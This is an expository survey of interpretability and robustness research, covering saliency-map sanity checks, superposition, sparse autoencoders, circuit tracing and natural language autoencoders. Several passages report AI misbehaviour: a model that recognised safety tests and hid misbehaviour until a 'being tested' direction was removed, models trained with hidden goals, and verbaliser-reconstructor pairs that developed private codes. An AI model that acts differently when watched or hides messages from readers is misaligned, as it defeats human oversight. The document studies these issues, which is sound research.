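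Much of Marcus's evidence consisted of mistakes by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often lost track of simple stories like this one. Later models improved greatly through more data, computation and training, as the opposing view predicted. Richard Sutton had argued forcefully for that view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), writing that general methods able to use more computation eventually overtake systems that rely on built-in human knowledge.

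Competition mathematics provides evidence for both positions. In 2024 Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, hybrid systems that combined learned models with formal proof. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of six while working only in ordinary language. The two sets of problems differed, but explicit symbolic machinery was no longer necessary at that level. However, many language models now write and run programs when they need exact calculation, which makes them hybrids in roughly Marcus's sense. The remaining disagreement is whether engineers must design the symbolic part in advance or a general learner can learn to use it as a tool.

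In image recognition, scaling up has a better record so far than compositional models or hybrids of the kind Marcus proposes. Web-scale adversarial training produced the 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and models trained on web images matched people on several of LAION-C's unusual distortions. No compositional or hybrid model has comparable results on tests this broad. But scale has not solved the problem that motivated these proposals, since models of every kind, including CLIP, still lose accuracy when objects appear in unfamiliar scenes.

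Lopez-Paz states the argument for scale in terms of invariance. With enough data, the training set would include every correlation under every condition. Cows would appear on grass, sand and snow, so the ground would stop predicting the animal and ordinary training would no longer favor using it. The objection is that the world keeps producing new conditions, so training data will never cover them all.

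Lopez-Paz's alternative keeps the large model and changes how people use it. A language model would list perspectives that might affect the answer to a question, answer from each, and keep only what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, it might answer as three different medical specialists. If the answers shared nothing, it should decline to answer. This is a sketch without experimental results, and Lopez-Paz identifies a serious weakness. All the answers come from one model, so an error throughout its training data would appear in all of them. Catching that error would take a different model, an outside source or an experiment.

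## What can interpretability research explain, and which programme should it follow?

Researchers can often find out what information a network holds partway through its computation. For a few narrow behaviours, they can also find the parts of the network that produce the answer. Nobody can explain most of what a large network does, and an explanation can look convincing without matching the network's computation. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account, apply partial knowledge to practical tasks, or build new networks that are designed to be understandable. For existing large models, applying partial knowledge to practical tasks has the best record so far.

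### Maps that barely depend on the network

Saliency maps colour the pixels that influenced a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage.

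| Method | What the map shows | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the class score for each pixel value | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last convolutional layer, as a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient times input | Each slope multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the picture stays recognisable |
| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values discarded at each ReLU on the way back | Map barely changes |

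A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that survives randomisation cannot show what the trained network learned. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, pixel values are zero everywhere except on the digit, so the product traces the digit whatever the gradients are. Maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

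In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images, because the labels were unrelated to them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If a saliency map of a CT scan looked the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

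A faithful explanation must therefore change when the network's computation does, but this is not sufficient. The gradient passes both tests, yet it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, not what the network would output if the whole background were removed.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object each network had to identify and looked different for a random network, so the method does carry some information about the network. In a photograph of a single object, though, nearly any map will highlight that object, and a viewer can't tell how much the network contributed.

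### Three features in two neurons

Even a faithful saliency map shows only which pixels matter. To find out what a network computes from them, researchers look at the values, called activations, of the neurons that make up each layer. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret alone. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns of activations. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small networks in 2022.

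Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record three features: a hull, a wheel and an ear. It can give each feature its own pattern across both neurons, with the three patterns 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pattern, adds the results and sets any negative total to zero.

| Picture contains | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for hull | Reading for wheel | Reading for ear |
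|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ear | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hull and wheel | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron takes part in all three patterns, so its value alone doesn't identify a feature. The readings are perfect when one feature is present, but too weak when two are, and they vanish when all three are. If each feature appears in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.7% of pictures, so the layer can represent a third feature with only rare errors.

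With more neurons and many more features, the activations $x$ are a sum of patterns $f_j$ multiplied by strengths $a_j$, most of which are zero for any one input:

$$x = \sum_{j} a_j f_j.$$

Researchers can record $x$, but they don't know the patterns or the strengths.

### Learning the features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover both. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record one layer's activations at each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns each list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned pattern and adds up the results to produce a copy, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

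$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big].$$

The first term is the copying error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it uses, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. After training, researchers or a language model read the text that activates each feature most strongly and name the feature. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal language.

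The autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning. In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could represent a picture of a hull and a wheel by using both features at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also learn a fourth pattern, (0.5, 0.87), for the combination. This would copy the activations equally well with a penalty of only $\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours a "hull and wheel" feature that the original network never used.

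Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well sparse autoencoders recover the patterns that make up activations. They made artificial activations of 100 values each by adding together about 20 patterns from a known set of 3,200. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, all four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the patterns behind them.

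Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues borrowed the idea of randomisation. They trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values and compared them with ordinary autoencoders.

| What the score measures | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations that the copy reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
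| How well a feature's written label predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes one fact and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps show that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They do not prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the least restricted version allowed each pattern to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves room for some learning.

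Some of the standard scores are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of them could worsen as an autoencoder trained, and recommended abandoning both. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish real differences between similar autoencoders from chance. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be insufficient. Scores for image models can be unreliable too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that one interpretability score hardly changed when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoder.

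### Simple probes do better on known concepts

If an autoencoder splits activations into meaningful features, those features should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's activations. On each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, it compared ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations, with probes trained on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

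Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 tasks. With plenty of training examples, adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but those choices did not improve results on the test data. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but they found no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

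Eight other tasks used test data that differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones on these tasks. One autoencoder probe, trained to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features, including one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved its performance on the test data. The probe had picked up misleading cues, as image classifiers do when they rely on backgrounds.

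*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that ordinary probes can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of features when the features are in superposition. In its toy example, an autoencoder failed to recover the features even when trained on the right answers, but sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding searches for the best combination of patterns for each input separately, which takes more computation than one pass through an encoder.

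The comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues is also a little unfair to autoencoders, because training a probe requires someone to name the concept and label examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find features that nobody had thought to look for. Finding such features remains the best reason to use an autoencoder, though its inventors hoped it would have a much larger role.

### Tracing a circuit and checking it

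A feature describes what a network represents at one point, while a circuit describes how the features or neurons at each stage produce those at the next, all the way to the output. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the following method at Anthropic.

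1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features of which few are active at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those layers. For the text under study, hold the attention pattern fixed and add corrections for the transcoder's errors, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output, and draw the contributions as a graph.
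4. Remove the weak contributions. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes in the graph tenfold, at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Strengthen or suppress a feature in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For instance, a model given the letter N completed the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These in turn activated features for "DAG".

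Changing features in the original model is an essential check, because the transcoder might reach the same answer by a different route. The changes mostly had the predicted effects. But without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the prompts on which the original was most confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. The method also fixes the attention pattern, so it shows what information moved between words but not why.

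Errors also compound along a circuit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a replacement score, the share of paths from input to output that pass through features and never through a correction. If features account for 90% of the influence at each of five steps, only about 59% of the influence along the whole path is free of corrections.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether a second network is necessary. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. For each of four sentence patterns, they took 300 pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" and ranked the neurons by their effect on the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is". They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and tested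 the model on 40 new pairs.

If $m$ is the average gap in favour of the right verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ within a model $M$ is

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose the whole model has a gap of 5, the circuit alone has 4.6, and the model with every neuron at its average has 1. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 90%, and the circuit leaves 10% of the behaviour unexplained. A second test does the reverse, setting the circuit to its average and leaving everything else running. If the circuit is complete, the preference for the right verb should disappear.

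About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token, gave almost perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier work had made neurons look much worse, partly because it examined the combined output of each MLP layer instead of the neurons inside it. That choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger.

By this measure the circuit accounts for almost all of the behaviour, but the behaviour is only a preference between two forms of a verb. The attention layers also kept running normally, so whatever they contribute lies outside the circuit. And knowing which 200 neurons are influential is not the same as knowing what each one does. Arora and colleagues got further in a second case study, where the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate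 step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

### Obstacles to a full account

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the obstacles to explaining whole networks. One of the most serious is that autoencoders copy a network's activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with copies from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A larger autoencoder makes smaller errors but needs more computation, and at the extreme, with one feature for every example, it would explain nothing. Computation is a problem even at current sizes, because each layer needs its own autoencoder, typically with more parameters than the layer itself.

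Autoencoders also assume that a network stores each concept as a direction, and the concept's intensity as the length along that direction. This is often roughly true, but some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a list of separate features does not explain that arrangement.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on text formatted as chats had them. This is awkward for a method meant to find a network's basic units. Even a perfect list of features would describe only the network's activations, and researchers would still have to work out how the weights transform them.

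A lack of theory underlies all this. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, so they can't prove that a given way of dividing up a network is the right one. Sharkey and colleagues think progress is possible anyway, because confused concepts can still be useful.

### Turning activations into sentences

A method from 2026 describes activations in ordinary English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error,

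$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\,\big],$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The descriptions start as imitations of text summaries, from which the reconstructor recovers 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. After training it recovers 60% to 80%.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The second line changed as intended about half the time. The rabbit in the description therefore corresponded to something that affected the output, but the failures mean that the description was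 incomplete or the edit imprecise.

Researchers have also used the method to find a real fault. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer started, and often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers then looked for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and found them. Anthropic now uses such descriptions when auditing new models before release.

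But the descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text against the text itself and found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Claims about what the model represents internally are harder to check. To test whether descriptions can reveal that a model has recognised a safety test, the researchers varied how realistic the tests looked. The descriptions mentioned testing less often when the tests looked more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflect something in the model.

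Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as the name "Little John" identifies a man who isn't little. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the problem by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and running the reconstructor again. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be present. Even so, the reconstruction score mostly reflects the general topic and would not reveal most false details.

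Dingeto also found a worse failure in small artificial examples, where the true content of every activation was known. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement reliably conveyed something else to the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor could not use these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own system by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. But paraphrasing keeps false claims intact, so this test could miss a code made of them. Testing with a separately trained reconstructor would be more convincing.

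More training does not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked scores on several tests during training. All the scores improved at first, but some later got worse while reconstruction kept improving. One of these measured whether a description mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made descriptions considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded throughout training described it only as an academic event, probably at a university.

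The same study contains some of the best evidence that descriptions of a model's activations reveal more than its own answers do. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, usually guessed an author's native language or age group, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Some of that advantage could come from the verbaliser, a trained language model that may draw its own conclusions. A larger model did much better from the text alone, so the method's value depends on how well the model under study can already answer without it.

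### The case for complete reverse engineering

The most ambitious programme aims to explain networks completely. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The programme's clearest successes involve tiny networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 8 plus 7 makes 3. It represented numbers as rotations and combined the rotations to get the sum. Nobody has explained a large language model in similar detail.

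Some researchers still defend the goal of fully explaining models' internals. Anthropic's interpretability team continues to study features and circuits, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers amplify them. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme in December 2025. The main argument for it is that two models can behave alike in tests for different reasons. One might behave well generally, and another only because it recognises that it is being tested. A full account of their internals would distinguish them, and could also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for.

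Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, even a full account of those mechanisms must be shown to be useful for some task. The dispute is therefore largely about whether researchers should expect useful results before they have a full account.

### Google DeepMind's turn to tasks

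In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained their change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It still regards complete reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but doubts that it is the best use of an additional researcher.

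Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. Those scores improved steadily, but the team concluded that it had learned little from this because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned more from practical tests, which largely refuted its prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

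Other reasons concern the networks. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than the prediction of a single next word. Also, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may partly compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does.

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and autoencoder features worked no better than this simple subtraction.

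A critic of the programme objected in 2026 that scoring methods by task performance crowds out research aimed at understanding. Methods that examine a network's internals take more effort than methods that don't, but are judged by the same scores. Research that explains something without beating a simple baseline then gets dropped, and over time the remaining work might improve scores but explain very little.

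This is a risk if the score measures only behaviour, such as how often a model lies. Google DeepMind responds that a task can also measure understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers had to discover it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of this kind, using behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An explanation of the mistake should help someone predict that effect. The researchers collected many such cases and had another AI model predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. That model could use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation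 oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

Predictions made with any of the three tools were no more accurate than those made from reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the detail that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. A natural language description explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier exercises with hidden goals, so success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

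The test let the predictor read activations but not change them, which excluded the interventions researchers use to check circuits, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless. But it did measure understanding, and it revealed a weakness that reconstruction scores had not revealed. This supports judging interpretability by tasks, provided that some of the tasks require a correct explanation and not just better behaviour.

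### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not explain opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and a user may not know when. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. One example was a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as a secret commercial model used in American courts.

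The argument is convincing for tables of meaningful facts like these. It is much harder to apply to photographs, because no short list of rules about pixel values can recognise a bird. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, offer a compromise. The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then identifies the species from those predictions alone. A person can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that the network predicted wrongly.

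These models were about 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on photographs of birds, depending on how Koh and colleagues trained them, and no less accurate on X-rays of knees. But someone has to choose the concepts and label training images with them, and the labels don't guarantee faithfulness. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a score for one concept can also carry unrelated information that helps the final prediction, similar to the private codes in Dingeto's experiments.

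For language models, one approach is to force most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that circuits in such models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That extra computation is harder to justify given that an ordinary Llama model has circuits of about 200 neurons, although people can't necessarily understand a circuit because it is small. Google DeepMind sees no sign that the computation needed for readable models will fall enough to make them practical for the most capable systems.

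Dingeto tried a less demanding version, which makes only chosen information readable. During training, small linear classifiers use one layer's activations to detect certain words from the text. Their errors count towards the model's loss, which pushes the model to keep those words easy to detect. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, any harm to next-token prediction from using 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. A run with 512 words and a heavier weight on the classifiers' errors typically lowered the probability of the correct next token by 13% to 18%.

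Newly trained probes could then detect the chosen words very reliably. A newly trained verbaliser described that content correctly less than half the time, so the probes are the better tool for this purpose. However, they cover only words selected before training, so they would miss anything nobody had thought to look for.

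## Do robustness and interpretability help each other?

Adversarial training makes image networks easier to interpret in several measurable ways, although the pictures that first suggested this are weak evidence. Interpretability's benefit to robustness is less certain. Superposition causes adversarial examples in toy networks, but nobody has shown how much it contributes to the fragility of real ones. Engineers have also used findings about models' internals to remove misleading cues, but simpler methods could usually match the results.

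### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed input gradients as images. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed the edges and outlines of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values for display. Researchers now call gradients of this second kind perceptually aligned. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues judged the images by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

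Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found the effect under randomised smoothing, so it is not specific to adversarial training. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found it after weak adversarial training, which left networks without high robustness, so a network's gradients can look sensible while the network is still easy to fool.

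Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface and produce another plausible photograph, while others move off it, towards static. If the part of the gradient along the surface has length 3 and the part pointing off it has length 4, the off-surface part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this fraction is also the share of the network's response to very slight random noise that comes from off-surface changes. If training reduces the off-surface part to length 1, its share drops to 10%, and the gradient mostly points towards changes that make sense to a person. In their experiments, gradients resembled those of an image generator more closely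 when networks were relatively insensitive to off-surface changes. They also found that excessively robust networks become insensitive to informative changes too.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one photograph until its last-layer values in a network nearly matched those of a second photograph, as in the companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The adjusted photograph still looked like the first when they used an ordinary network, but came to look like the second when they used a robust one. For the robust network, a close match required a much larger change than the network had been trained to resist.

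They also adjusted images to maximise a single value inside a network. In robust networks this produced recognisable patterns, which were similar whatever the starting image. The same patterns appeared in the test photographs for which that value was highest. In ordinary networks, the patterns were mostly unrecognisable.

### Testing more than appearance

Adversarial training can make a network's gradients clearer without making them more faithful as explanations. An ordinary network's noisy gradient already describes its behaviour correctly, because the network does respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training changes the network so that its behaviour is easier to describe, while the method of explanation stays the same.

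People also use gradients for the stronger purpose of finding the pixels that matter for the task. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this use in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*.

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that keeps only the lowest-ranked 10%.
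3. Train a new network on each copy and compare their accuracy.

If the ranking is right, the first copy should give higher accuracy. It did so fairly consistently when the gradients came from robust networks, but rankings from ordinary networks worked in some cases and failed badly in others.

This test identifies pixels that carry information about the label, which may not be the pixels that the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which half of each image determined the label. One half, chosen at random, contained a handwritten digit, and the other contained a meaningless square patch. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage between images, in which an ordinary network is sensitive to the top half of every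 image because digits appear there in some of them.

The largest test with people suggests a more modest benefit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about individual units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic images made by following the gradient.

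Participants did substantially better on a robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary version when they were shown synthetic pictures. They did better still with real photographs, scoring about 80% across the networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Robust training therefore improved the synthetic pictures much more clearly than it improved the units themselves. Scores fell sharply when the two new photographs were harder to tell apart.

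### Smaller circuits in a language model

Understanding single units is only a step towards explaining a computation. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, asked whether robust training also makes circuits smaller. Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) further on the same billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and the others with attacks on the token embeddings.

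The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Both the ordinary copy and the most robust one got more than 99% right. Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's parts, kept the most important, and gave all the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. The table shows how many connections it took to recover a given share of each model's normal preference for the right name.

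| Share of the behaviour recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Robust training cut the circuit needed for a nearly complete account of the behaviour to an eighth of the size, though it did not help with a rough account. The counts are coarse because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, but the advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models and with a different training text.

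At the positions that mattered for the task, 1,196 sparse autoencoder features were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary one. A researcher who saw only those counts would expect the robust model's circuits to be smaller at every level, which they were not, so feature counts are an unreliable guide to circuit size. The robust model also got worse at another task, choosing a year later than one mentioned in the text. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model, on a scale where 0 means no useful preference and 1 is perfect. The evidence so far comes from one small model and one well-matched task.

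### Can overlapping features cause adversarial examples?

Superposition is one reason robust networks might be easier to interpret. Overlapping features are hard to read separately, and an attacker can change the reading of one by adding to the others. In the layer that stores a hull, a wheel and an ear in two neurons, adding to one feature lowers the reading of each of the other two by half the amount added. Adding 0.4 of a wheel and 0.4 of an ear therefore cuts the hull reading from 1 to 0.6, although the hull itself hasn't changed.

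An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would change all three features at once, which shifts the hull reading $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ times as much as changing the hull alone. If a layer spreads $k$ features evenly over $m$ neurons, this factor is $\sqrt{k/m}$. For 100 features in 20 neurons, it is about 2.2 if we ignore the steps that set negative readings to zero.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per neuron. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks 80% as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant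 to say how much this explains about real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a more conventional gradient attack. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 neurons, and varied how often features appeared. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training then lowered the number of features per neuron.

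Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis reply that rarer features should make attacks harder, which would hide the trend. The adversarially trained networks also followed the trend without any change in the data. But they were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

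Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after an attack and count only the cases where the network was wrong. When the network had as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack budget produced no adversarial examples. With fewer neurons, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Adding classes while keeping the number of neurons fixed lowered robust accuracy.

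The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

### How much of this reaches real networks

Superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, at least in a toy network. Stevinson and colleagues say it may not be necessary, and the evidence from real networks is much less direct.

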